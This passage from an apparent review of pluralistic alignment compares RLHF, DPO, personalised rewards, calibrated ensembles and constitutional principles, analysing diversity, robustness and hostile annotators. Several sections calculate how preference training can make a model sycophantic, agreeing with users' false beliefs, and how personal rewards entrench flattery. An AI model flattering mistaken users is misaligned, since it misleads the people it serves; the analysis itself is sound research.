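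The first term also needs an assumption that is missing from the proof. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that the median approaches the average as the number of annotators grows, which is true of symmetric populations but not in general. If 80% of students give the Pell Grant information a weight of −0.05 and 20% give it 0.9, the average is 0.14 but the median stays near −0.05 however many students take part, so the method would leave the information out. The method resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly people feel, so it also ignores strong needs that a minority reports honestly.

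Testing whether a method can be manipulated is also difficult. An and Du list strategic manipulation and distribution shift among the open problems for learned systems that combine people's preferences. For auctions designed by machine learning, researchers search for profitable lies to estimate how much a bidder could gain from them. A weak search underestimates the gain, so the auction looks harder to manipulate than it is. A similar test of RLHF would have the same problem.

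### Which threats create the conflict

Diversity and robustness don't conflict when the mix of users changes, as long as the developer has identified the groups and can compare their values. They also don't conflict when annotators make careless mistakes that are independent of the answers, because additional labels average those mistakes out. An attacker who only writes prompts can't influence whose preferences shaped the policy, so defending against hostile prompts doesn't require the developer to discard anyone's labels.

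Diversity and robustness conflict when an attacker can add labels and the developer doesn't know who made them. Public feedback from anonymous accounts is especially vulnerable, since one person may control many accounts. Suppose instead that a developer draws annotators at random from a list of verified people and has good reason to believe that at most 1% are hostile. If 40% of the annotators dissent, honest dissenters must make up at least 39% of all annotators, so the developer has no justification for filtering out the dissenters as a group.

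Outside evidence also helps with questions of fact. Experts can check some of the answers, so the developer can identify unreliable annotators without judging them by whether they agree with the majority. No such check exists for a question like whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

A developer who wants to give weight to strong needs has to rely on people to report their own needs, which gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. Identity checks don't stop this, because the people who exaggerate are genuine members of the population.

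## What experiments on language models have measured

Experiments on trained models can show whether improving a model on one goal makes it worse on another. Most measure how well a model handles new prompts and how varied its answers are, but few measure whose values it reflects.

### Better on new prompts, but less varied

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of getting answers from the seven-billion-parameter base model LLaMA: supervised fine-tuning alone, full RLHF, and best-of-16, in which the fine-tuned model writes 16 answers and a reward model picks one.

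The experiments used two tasks, summarisation and instruction following. The summarisation models learned from Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons, and were also tested on news articles. For instruction following, the new prompts came from other public datasets and from a set of instructions with several steps each. GPT-4 judged every answer against a reference answer.

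Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and new prompts, most clearly when the new prompts differed most from the training data. They also drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured how much the answers differed in wording, meaning and logical content. Answers to the same prompt varied much less after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. Across different prompts, the reduction in variety was smaller and appeared only on some measures.

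Those two kinds of variety matter in different situations. A model that always summarises a given post in the same words, but uses different words for different posts, has plenty of the second kind but none of the first. That is fine for summaries, but someone who wants ten ideas for a story needs the first kind.

The instruction-following comparison slightly disadvantages supervised training. The supervised model learned to imitate answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which also produced the reference answers, so a perfect imitator could only tie with the reference. In their own training runs, Kirk and colleagues used a single KL weight, 0.05, so we can't tell how much variety a stronger penalty would have preserved. They leave open whether the tension is fundamental or a defect of current methods.

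*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its complete answers. It finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently, so a single diversity score can fail to show which training stage reduced diversity.

### Four preference methods under shift

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a student research workshop paper, extended this comparison to more training methods and to safety. Besides DPO, it tested PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in the usual RLHF recipe. It also tested KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised training and needs no reference model. The base model was again LLaMA-7B, with some tests on Qwen2.

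The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests. The first column uses requests like those in training, and the other two use requests from different datasets.

| Method | Familiar requests | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
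| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

The supervised model did poorly partly because it had seen only general instructions, while the preference methods also learned from safety data. ORPO, KTO, PPO and DPO can be compared more fairly because they started from the same model and drew on the same pool of data. On DataAdvisor, their rates ranged from 2% to 46%. A developer could therefore gain a lot of robustness to this shift by changing the method, without consulting anyone new or discarding anyone's labels. Most false refusal rates were below 2.5%, so the safer models were not refusing everything.

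The methods scored similarly on a combined measure of variety, but every method except ORPO produced answers that varied less in meaning than those from supervised fine-tuning. ORPO was also the least safe of the four under shift, which looks like the trade-off that Kirk and colleagues found. But KTO lost variety and still complied with about a third of the DataAdvisor requests, so giving up variety evidently isn't enough to make a model robust.

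Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, can recover some of the lost variety after training. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 made answers more varied but less concise. Factual accuracy didn't fall, and safety didn't necessarily decline.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged the responses. In a separate check, human annotators agreed with 98% of its verdicts on whether a model had complied with a harmful request, but with only 63% of its verdicts on conciseness. The safety figures are therefore more reliable than the finding about concise answers.

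### Variety in the training data

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that supervised training generalised at least as well as reinforcement learning on a set of decision-making tasks when the training data included varied instructions and worked reasoning. The paper attributes earlier failures to generalise largely to training on prompts with one fixed wording, which let the model rely on superficial features of the prompt.

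*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives a theoretical condition for this. In its model, each type of problem has K possible kinds of answer, and new problems require a different mix of them. After supervised training, the shortfall in score on new problems is on the order of 1/K³ or less if every kind of answer they need had a probability of at least 1/log K in training. Since probabilities add up to one, at most log K kinds can meet that condition, so the guarantee covers only the most common kinds of answer. With K = 100 and natural logarithms, that is at most four kinds.

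*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) found that fine-tuning on more varied solutions can improve generalisation after reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo3-7B on either similar or diverse worked solutions to puzzles of difficulty 1 to 5. They then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning on puzzles up to difficulty 10 and tested them on puzzles up to difficulty 15. On puzzle types missing from the supervised fine-tuning data, the diverse version's success rate within eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher.

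Given eight attempts at each problem, the version trained on diverse data solved 1,133 problems that the other version missed, and failed on 53 that the other solved. It solved 95.67% of the problems the other version solved, so the totals must have been about 2,300 for the diverse-data version and 1,220 for the other. Eight varied attempts are more likely to include a correct answer than eight similar ones, but in tests on two Qwen3 models the diverse data also helped when the model had only one attempt.

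This weakens the idea that a model must lose variety to generalise. However, the variety here is in prompts and worked solutions, and even a large set of solutions can come from people who share the same values.

### Varied answers and represented people

Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Janiak and colleagues compared their models' answers with the opinions of any population. Their diversity scores measure how much the answers differ from one another, not how well those answers serve people who disagree.

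The earlier three-answer example, in which B is a compromise that both groups value fairly highly, illustrates this.

| Policy | Variety of answers | Value to the 60% group | Value to the 40% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B, in the same words | None | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| A 60% of the time, C 40% | High | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Always A, in 16 different wordings | High in wording, low in meaning | 1.0 | 0 |

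A diversity measure would rank the first policy lowest, although it has the highest average value and is the best of the three for the smaller group. The third policy would score well on distinct wording even though it does not account for the preferences of 40% of users.

Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model may give many different answers because people disagree or because it lacks the knowledge to answer. A narrow range of answers can be right when people agree. If nearly everyone wants a model to refuse a dangerous request, 16 refusals out of 16 represent them well.

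In a review of 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects, only 29 specified both the kind of pluralism they aimed for and a real population, or part of one, whose opinions would count as the standard. Of the 38 cases in which those works paired a kind of pluralism with a population, 18 concerned matching the spread of opinion, 16 following a specified perspective, and four covering the range of views.

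### Does RLHF give the majority 99%?

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites 2023 work by Santurkar and colleagues as evidence that RLHF reduces variation and narrows distributional pluralism. A more specific claim is that RLHF models assign more than 99% of the probability to the majority's opinion.

That can't be true of RLHF in general. If there are two possible answers and the starting model gives each half the time, the exact solution from earlier implies the following thresholds.

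| KL weight β | Split of opinion at which the majority's answer reaches about 99% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99–1 |
| 0.4 | 87–13 |
| 0.1 | 62–38 |
| 0.05 | 56–44 |

Kirk and colleagues trained with a weight β of 0.05, while Janiak and colleagues used 0.4 in their PPO runs. Figures near 99% would be unsurprising at 0.05 but would require a large majority at 0.4. This comparison is rough because developers often rescale rewards, which changes the effect of a given β.

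An answer that a trained model gives 99% of the time may not be the majority's, because the result also depends on the starting model. If the starting model gives the majority's answer only 1% of the time, training with β = 1 and a 60–40 split raises that to only about 1.5%. Researchers therefore need survey data on the same question before they can conclude that a model's extremely confident answer is the majority's.

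### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models on disagreement between real people. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through an online platform. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. An uncensored model wrote the answers in response to prompts related to gender. On average, about three people rated each answer, and they disagreed to some extent in 85% of cases.

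Paying the thousand or so participants cost about $6,000, or 22 cents per rating, which is well within an academic budget. Because each person rated only five answers, the ratings also contain a lot of independent information. If any two of a person's ratings have a correlation of 0.1, then by the survey formula used earlier, the 5,475 toxicity ratings are equivalent to about 3,900 independent ones, whereas 200,000 labels from 40 people were equivalent to only about 400. However, the participants weren't a random sample, and conservatives and older people were underrepresented.

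Ali and colleagues then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' outputs from 0 to 1. The label counts below are calculated from the size of the dataset.

| Treatment of disagreement | Labels | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
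| Average the ratings, rounded | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Use one rater per answer | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information and that inclusive methods improve safety.

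Differences in the amount of data may explain part of this. Keeping every rating gives three times as many labels as voting, and keeping only unanimous answers gives less than a twentieth as many as voting.

Averaging is a better test because it produces exactly as many labels as voting, and it reduced toxicity 45% more. An average hides disagreement as thoroughly as a vote does, but it preserves some information about the strength of the ratings. If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 5, the vote gives 1 and the rounded average gives 2. When an answer has only two raters and they disagree, a majority vote picks one of their ratings at random, which may be why voting did little better than using a single rater.

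The effect of the rating scale fits this explanation. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings. The yes-or-no version also left out neutral ratings, so it had less data.

Keeping every rating is close to ordinary pooled RLHF, because training ignores who gave each rating. The experiment is good evidence against discarding ratings before training, but it doesn't test whether a minority gets acceptable answers.

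### Models trained on different groups

Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. The choice between combining ratings by vote and keeping every rating affected toxicity more than twice as much as the raters' gender did.

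The differences between the groups' ratings were also modest. Ali and colleagues write that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, which their regression table shows is a difference in odds. If women had a 50% chance of giving a rating above some level, men would have about a 45% chance. People within each group also disagreed a lot, so demographic groups are poor substitutes for groups of people who share values.

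GPT-4o-mini scored every model by a single standard, but the groups disagreed about what the standard should be, so the scores don't show that one group's feedback makes better models. Conservative and Black participants rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness, so they may have been happier with the models that scored lower. Two experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but their agreement doesn't show what each group would have thought. Ali and colleagues didn't ask members of a group to judge the model trained on their own feedback.

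One result does show a trade-off between values. Training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243. Adding the ratings for emotional awareness cut that reduction to 0.159, while emotional awareness rose from 0.068 to 0.084, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Both scores were still better than those of the untrained models. Ali and colleagues report no test under distribution shift, so their safety results cover toxicity in ordinary use, not resistance to attack.

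### Do different models give the same answers?

If many models give similar answers, users can't get a much wider range by switching models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, argues that models do give similar answers in open-ended tasks. In its main example, 25 models each responded 50 times to a request for a metaphor about time, and the answers reportedly formed just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

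In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that models' metaphors for time form two clusters, using 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rare comparisons. In responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, the figures were 90.2% for rivers and 3.3% for weaving. The metaphors therefore concentrate on one answer rather than forming two clusters. Time was also an unusually favourable example for finding such concentration, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

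Schaeffer and colleagues' other main criticism is that the baseline was too low. Jiang and colleagues counted two answers as converging if their similarity score was above a threshold such as 0.8, and compared the scores with those for answers to unrelated prompts, which are typically about 0.11. Any two metaphors about time would score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

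There was also no human baseline. If most people would also write about a river when asked for a metaphor about time, the models would be representative in this respect. Ali and colleagues do cite a human comparison for preferences. Zhang, Milli and others found in 2025 that preferences varied much less among 21 language models than among 15,000 people in five countries.

The metaphors can't show that preference training causes the sameness, because they come from finished models that may share much of their pretraining data. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so at least some of the variety can be recovered without retraining.

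### When people reward agreement

Sycophancy, or agreeing with mistaken users, is a useful test case because better representation may not fix it. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude from their survey that sycophancy varies with the task, the preference data and the training setup.

A small calculation shows how a slight bias in the preference data could become a strong one in the trained policy. Suppose a user states a false belief, and annotators choose between an answer that agrees and one that politely corrects the user. If they prefer agreement 55% of the time, then with β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained policy agrees 88% of the time, compared with 12% if annotators prefer agreement 45% of the time.

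Recruiting a larger or more representative group wouldn't help if 55% is the true figure for the whole population. A policy that reflects what people choose would then be unreliable whenever a user is mistaken, so representativeness and robustness can conflict even with enough labels and computation.

This conflict depends on treating people's immediate choices as their values. The same annotators might choose the correction if they knew the user's belief was false. Expert checks can help with questions of fact, but on questions of taste the user may want agreement.

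### Effects the experiments don't separate

The next table compares what the main experiments varied and tested.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Change they tested | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Training method | New prompts | Quality and variety of answers |
| Janiak and colleagues | Training method and temperature | New prompts, some harmful | Safety, accuracy, style and variety |
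| Ali and colleagues | Groups of raters, treatment of disagreement, rating scale and training method | None reported | Toxicity and emotional awareness |
| *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces* | Variety and amount of worked solutions | Harder and unfamiliar puzzles | Puzzles solved |

None of these experiments varied annotator diversity, labelling budget and distribution shift together. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces* has the closest design. It compared similar and diverse data at two sizes, 50,000 and 200,000 examples, and tested the models on unfamiliar problems. But the diversity was in ways of solving a puzzle, and there is no reason to expect disagreement about values to have the same effect.

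Combining results from separate experiments doesn't fill the gap, because "diversity" means different things across them. The loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues measured could occur even if every annotator had the same values, because a weak KL penalty lets the policy concentrate on the favourite answer. Showing that the loss came from suppressing minority views would therefore require data on who holds which view.

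The benefit of asking more people is also hard to separate from the benefit of having more labels. When Ali and colleagues kept every rating, they used more labels from the same pool of people. Varying the number of people while holding the total number of labels fixed would separate these effects, but none of the four experiments does this.

The MaxMin-RLHF experiments measured outcomes for two simulated groups, and the group-robust training experiments measured them for five countries. So few groups are of little use for identifying exponential growth. Between two and five groups, a quantity that grows with the square of the number of groups rises from 4 to 25, while one that doubles with each added group rises from 4 to 32.

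## Models with more than one reward: personalisation, steering and written principles

The impossibility results for pooled training assume one reward and one policy for everybody. In the three-answer example, the best compromise under that assumption is B, worth 0.8 to the larger group and 0.7 to the smaller. A model that can identify a user's group could give A to one group and C to the other, so everyone would get an answer worth 1.0.

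This drops the sixth premise of the repaired trilemma, that one policy has to serve everyone without adjusting to the user. It doesn't affect the premises about attackers. A policy for one person still has to behave well in every context.

### A person as a short list of weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write each user's reward as a weighted sum:

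reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + w_d × feature_d

A neural network computes the features from the prompt and the answer. The features are the same for every user, but each user has their own weights. If the features were detail and warmth, for instance, someone who likes detailed, dry answers would have a positive weight on detail and a negative weight on warmth.

The developer first fits the features and the raters' weights together, using comparisons tagged with the rater who made them. When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights. This second step is an ordinary logistic regression, which is fast and can't get stuck on a poor solution.

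The weighted sum can replace a very large number of separate reward models. In the main experiment, each simulated user either liked or disliked each of 13 features, so there were 2¹³, or 8,192, types of user. Giving each type its own reward model would mean training 8,192 of them, whereas the weighted sum needs 13 weights per user. With 30 features, there would be over a billion types but only 30 weights to learn per user. In the 13-feature case, thirteen comparisons would reveal a user's type exactly if each pair of answers differed on only one feature.

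Barreto and colleagues had their model learn 32 features from about 61,000 comparisons labelled by 60 simulated raters, instead of giving it the true features. They then measured how well it predicted the choices of 500 new users.

| Labels from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled reward model scored 62.6% on the same task, so with five labels or fewer, personalisation did worse than ignoring the user's identity. It would be sensible to start new users on the pooled reward and switch to a personalised one after about ten comparisons. Reweighting the pooled model's own features for each user gave 62.9% with ten labels, almost no improvement, so it matters that the first stage keeps track of who labelled what.

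All the users in these experiments were simulated. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used publicly available reward models, each trained on human preferences, as the users. The personalised model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases, but the test excluded the comparisons on which nearly all the simulated users agreed, and this exclusion favours personalisation.

### Many raters, several labels each

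Barreto and colleagues also bound the difference between a reward model's average loss on the training data and its average loss across the population. With m raters who give n labels each, the difference is at most

(1 / 3m) × (g + √(g² + 18 × g × m × (v_within / n + v_between)))

Here the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and g is ln(2/δ), where δ is the chance that the bound fails. The term v_within is the variance of the loss across one person's comparisons, and v_between is the variance of each person's average loss across people.

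Suppose v_within is 0.05, v_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, and the developer can afford 200,000 labels.

| Raters | Labels each | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5,000 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.010 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 0.0015 |

With 40 raters, even infinitely many labels would leave the bound at 0.084, because n divides only the first variance.

The bound is lowest with one label per rater, and Barreto and colleagues suggest recruiting as many raters as possible. But a developer who wants personal rewards would do better to collect several labels from each of many raters. One label reveals almost nothing about a person's weights, just as anonymous single labels couldn't reveal hidden groups in the earlier case.

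The formula covers one fixed reward model, but training searches among many, so g has to include the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different candidates. Without assumptions about the candidates' structure, that logarithm can be as large as the number of users times the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible answers, which is far too large to be tractable. The shared features make personal rewards tractable, so the approach depends on whether people's values have that shared structure.

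### Inferring a hidden variable

An earlier paper, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), represents each person's tastes with a hidden variable and doesn't assume a weighted sum. An encoder network reads a few comparisons by the same person and produces a probability distribution over this variable. The reward model takes the variable as an extra input. The training objective favours accurate predictions of the person's choices and includes a KL penalty for moving the distribution away from a standard one.

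If the first few comparisons are ambiguous, the distribution stays wide, and the system can choose its next question to narrow it. Poddar and colleagues report gains of 10% to 25% over earlier methods on language tasks. They also had to bound the rewards. Comparisons don't determine the scale of a person's rewards, so without bounds some users' rewards may come out far larger than others' and dominate the training of a shared policy.

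Barreto and colleagues compared the two methods on four raters who had also supplied training data. The simpler method, the weighted sum, was about as accurate (61.6%) as the hidden variable (61.5%). *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines the two methods, using an encoder to infer a new user's weights.

### A user outside the shared features

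Suppose a new user relies on a screen reader and cares only about how well an answer reads aloud, a quality that mattered to nobody in the training data. If that quality varies independently of the shared features, no weighting of those features will predict this user's choices better than chance, however many labels the user supplies.

More often, the missing quality will be partly correlated with the shared ones. Short sentences, for example, may help. If the user's true reward gaps and the best available substitute are normally distributed with correlation ρ, they point the same way with probability

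1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

This is 67% for ρ = 0.5 and 80% for ρ = 0.8. At 80%, the user would look as well served as a typical user in Barreto and colleagues' experiment. But the policy would be optimised for short sentences, and the correlation may not hold under strong optimisation, for the same reason that an accurate reward model can train a bad policy.

Some versions of the method exclude more people. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe, a similar weighted-sum method by Bose and colleagues. According to Barreto and colleagues, LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to one. No valid weights can then represent a user who dislikes something every rater liked, unless the opposite taste is among the learned directions.

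Barreto and colleagues tested a changed population by varying how common each preference was among the raters while keeping the new users the same. Both models lost accuracy, but the pooled one lost much more, which is good evidence that the other is robust to changed proportions. But every new user still cared about the same 13 features, so the test doesn't show how well either model would work for someone who cares about other features.

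Recruiting more raters makes it more likely that small groups are represented. If 1% of the population cares about a certain quality, a random sample of 60 raters has a 55% chance of including none of them. About 460 raters bring that chance down to 1%, although one rater's labels may still be too few for the model to learn the quality. The number of raters needed grows in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group, so recruiting them is expensive, but the number doesn't grow exponentially.

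A developer can also detect the problem by holding back some of the user's labels. If the personal reward predicts those labels no better than chance, and the user makes the same choices when asked again, the features are probably missing something that affects the user's choices.

### Ensembles that disagree as people do

Personal rewards require the developer to know who made each comparison. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train a small set of rewards, each with a weight, from comparisons that several anonymous people have labelled. They call the set pairwise calibrated if its internal disagreement matches the population's. When 60% of people prefer A to B, rewards with 60% of the weight should score A higher. The calibration error is the average over pairs of answers of

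(share of rewards that prefer the first answer − share of people who prefer it)²

In the three-answer population, two rewards together have zero error if one ranks A, B, C with weight 0.6 and the other ranks C, B, A with weight 0.4. A single reward always puts all its weight on one side, so its error is at least 0.4², or 0.16.

A small ensemble can be accurate. If a developer could pick K people at random and use their true rewards, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4K). With 25 rewards, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of no more than ten percentage points, regardless of population size. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with every vote share known. Halpern and colleagues therefore use a heuristic. They fit one reward to the vote shares, fit the next to the remaining error, readjust the weights and repeat. The computation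 grows in proportion to the number of rewards.

They trained ensembles of eight rewards on four datasets, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. On new prompts, two to four rewards were often enough to get below the lowest error any single reward could achieve, and gains tapered off at around six.

That comparison treats a single reward as all-or-nothing, but in the three-answer example the fitted Bradley-Terry reward predicts probabilities with a squared error of only about 0.001. Halpern and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that a trained policy mainly follows the order of the rewards. They are right when the KL penalty is weak, since the same reward then produced a policy that gave A 93% of the time.

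A more serious limitation is that many ensembles fit the same votes. Suppose five equally weighted rewards rank the answers ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA and CAB. Together they reproduce all three 60–40 splits exactly, yet none of them matches the smaller group's actual ranking, CBA. If each reward has its own policy and the system picks one at random, users get B 40% of the time, although B is nobody's favourite. Both groups are better off here than with the true ensemble, but only by luck. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't tell from pairwise votes which answer people would pick from a larger set, and would need rankings to find out.

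Calibration also doesn't distinguish honest minorities from hostile ones. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove rewards that disagree with the population unusually often and still keep some calibration, but the guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. Even in their Reddit summaries dataset, which has the most agreement of their four datasets, an average of 16% of judgements go against the majority. Under one setting of the theorem, with a starting calibration error of 0.01, developers remove only rewards that disagree with people more than 88% of the time. Even then, the removed rewards could have held half the weight, and the error could rise to 0.36.

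After training the ensemble, a developer can show users several answers, merge the answers into one, let each user choose a policy, or pick a policy at random in proportion to the weights. Picking at random often gives people an answer meant for somebody else, which letting users choose avoids.

### Varying the strength of preferences

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, keep a single policy but change how training treats the strength of a preference. In ordinary DPO, β also sets how sharply people's choices are assumed to depend on the gap between two answers. MixDPO replaces that fixed number with a distribution, which it learns during training:

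loss = −log(average over β of 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)))

The gap is the log-probability ratio of the preferred answer, relative to the starting model, minus that of the rejected one.

As a simplified case, suppose β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, instead of always 0.1, and a label contradicts the policy with a gap of −60. The loss on that label drops from 6.0 to 2.2, and its pull on the policy falls from 0.100 to 0.015. So labels that strongly contradict the policy count for less. This should help with careless or hostile labels, but an honest minority's labels can contradict the policy just as strongly.

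MixDPO uses the same distribution of β for every comparison, so it doesn't learn which people feel strongly. Imai and colleagues state that it models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement over what quality is. In the three-answer example, it would still have to rank the answers in a single order.

The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each trained model's answer to that of the supervised model it started from. The log-normal and gamma versions assume different shapes for the distribution.

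| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

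PRISM and Community Alignment were designed to capture diverse values, while the HH dataset covers only helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-normal version of MixDPO never did worse than DPO, though several of its gains are small for a test of 425 prompts. The gamma version had the largest gains but lost 11 and 17 points on HH. Imai and colleagues argue that MixDPO reduces to something like ordinary DPO when preferences are uniform, but the losses on HH are hard to reconcile with that claim.

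On PRISM, MixDPO also widened the average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers for groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a policy can widen that gap by becoming more confident without ranking more pairs correctly.

The method added little to DPO's training time, 2% in the log-normal version and about 10% in the gamma version. But Imai and colleagues report no test with corrupted labels or an attacker, so its robustness remains a conjecture based on the formula.

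### Rules instead of comparisons

People can also agree on written principles and leave the comparisons to a model, as in Constitutional AI. Conitzer and colleagues describe how the principles are turned into training data. The developer repeatedly draws a principle and asks the model to revise its latest answer to fit that principle, then trains on the final revision as an example answer. When a second model compares two answers, the developer uses the probability it gives to each answer as the label, not just its choice.

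Anthropic's researchers chose the original principles informally, for research purposes. Conitzer and colleagues think developers of widely used systems need a more principled way to decide who contributes. They suggest convening randomly selected citizens' assemblies, electing representatives, or letting people delegate their say to someone they trust.

A public consultation on principles needs few participants. If about 2,100 randomly chosen people vote on 20 principles, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99.9% confidence that all 20 estimates of public support are within five percentage points of the true values. As with average ratings, a hostile 1% of voters could shift the measured support for a principle by at most one percentage point.

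However, majority votes on separate principles can produce an inconsistent set, even if each voter's views are consistent. Suppose three equally large groups vote on how a model should treat questions about dangerous medicines.

| Principle | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer adults' questions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Believe users who say they are adults | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
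| Answer anyone who says they are an adult | Yes | No | No | No |

Each group accepts the third principle only if it accepts the first two. The majority accepts the first two and rejects the third. A model trained on this list would get contradictory labels, depending on which principle the developer drew.

Someone could edit the list to remove the contradiction, but they would then be deciding something the public had left open. The model that applies the principles makes similar decisions about what the words mean in each case. If it misinterprets a principle, the mistake affects every label based on that principle, and consulting more people doesn't correct it. But principles can cover prompts that no annotator has seen, which a fixed set of comparisons does only if the reward model generalises.

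### Decisions that affect other people

Personal rewards work best when an answer matters only to the person who asked. Two residents can read different essays about car-free streets, but the city has to make one decision about each street for both of them. Helping a user write a cruel message to a neighbour also affects someone else, and the system has no weights for the neighbour. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences is useful when a system must choose one action. They also point out that accurately predicting each user's preferences doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in the wider population.

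Personalisation can also reward flattery. Suppose half of users prefer an answer that agrees with their mistaken belief in 80% of comparisons, and the other half prefer it in 30%. The average is 55%, as in the earlier sycophancy example, where the pooled policy agreed 88% of the time. With the same settings, personal policies agree with the first half almost always and with the second half about once in 5,000 answers. Overall flattery falls from 88% to about 50%, but the people who most like being agreed with almost never hear a correction.

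Barreto and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn of polarisation and echo chambers. They argue that developers can separate matters of taste from matters of fact when they collect data, and that the language model is also a safeguard. In their experiments, the personal reward is only used to choose among answers the model has already written, so if all of those answers are accurate, the user's preferences mostly affect style.

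That safeguard weakens as the number of candidates grows. If the model writes a false but flattering answer 5% of the time, a set of four candidates includes at least one such answer in 19% of cases, and a set of 40 in 87%. Selecting by a personal reward that favours flattery will tend to pick that answer. The safeguard also disappears if the developer uses personal rewards to train the policy itself.

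Halpern and colleagues prefer small ensembles to full personalisation, partly because a user who chooses among a few policies, each reflecting many people's judgements, can't get one that mirrors every personal bias. Defenders of personal rewards can answer that a small ensemble may leave out the unusual users who gain most from personalisation. Barreto and colleagues argue that personalisation would serve people with minority views better and make them better able to take part in public debate.

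Developers can limit how far users steer a model by adding to the reward a term that users cannot change. Suppose personal preferences can raise an unsafe answer's reward by at most 5 points relative to a safe one, and the developer subtracts 7 points from every unsafe answer. The unsafe answer's reward is then at least 2 points lower. With β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives the unsafe answer less than 2% of the time.

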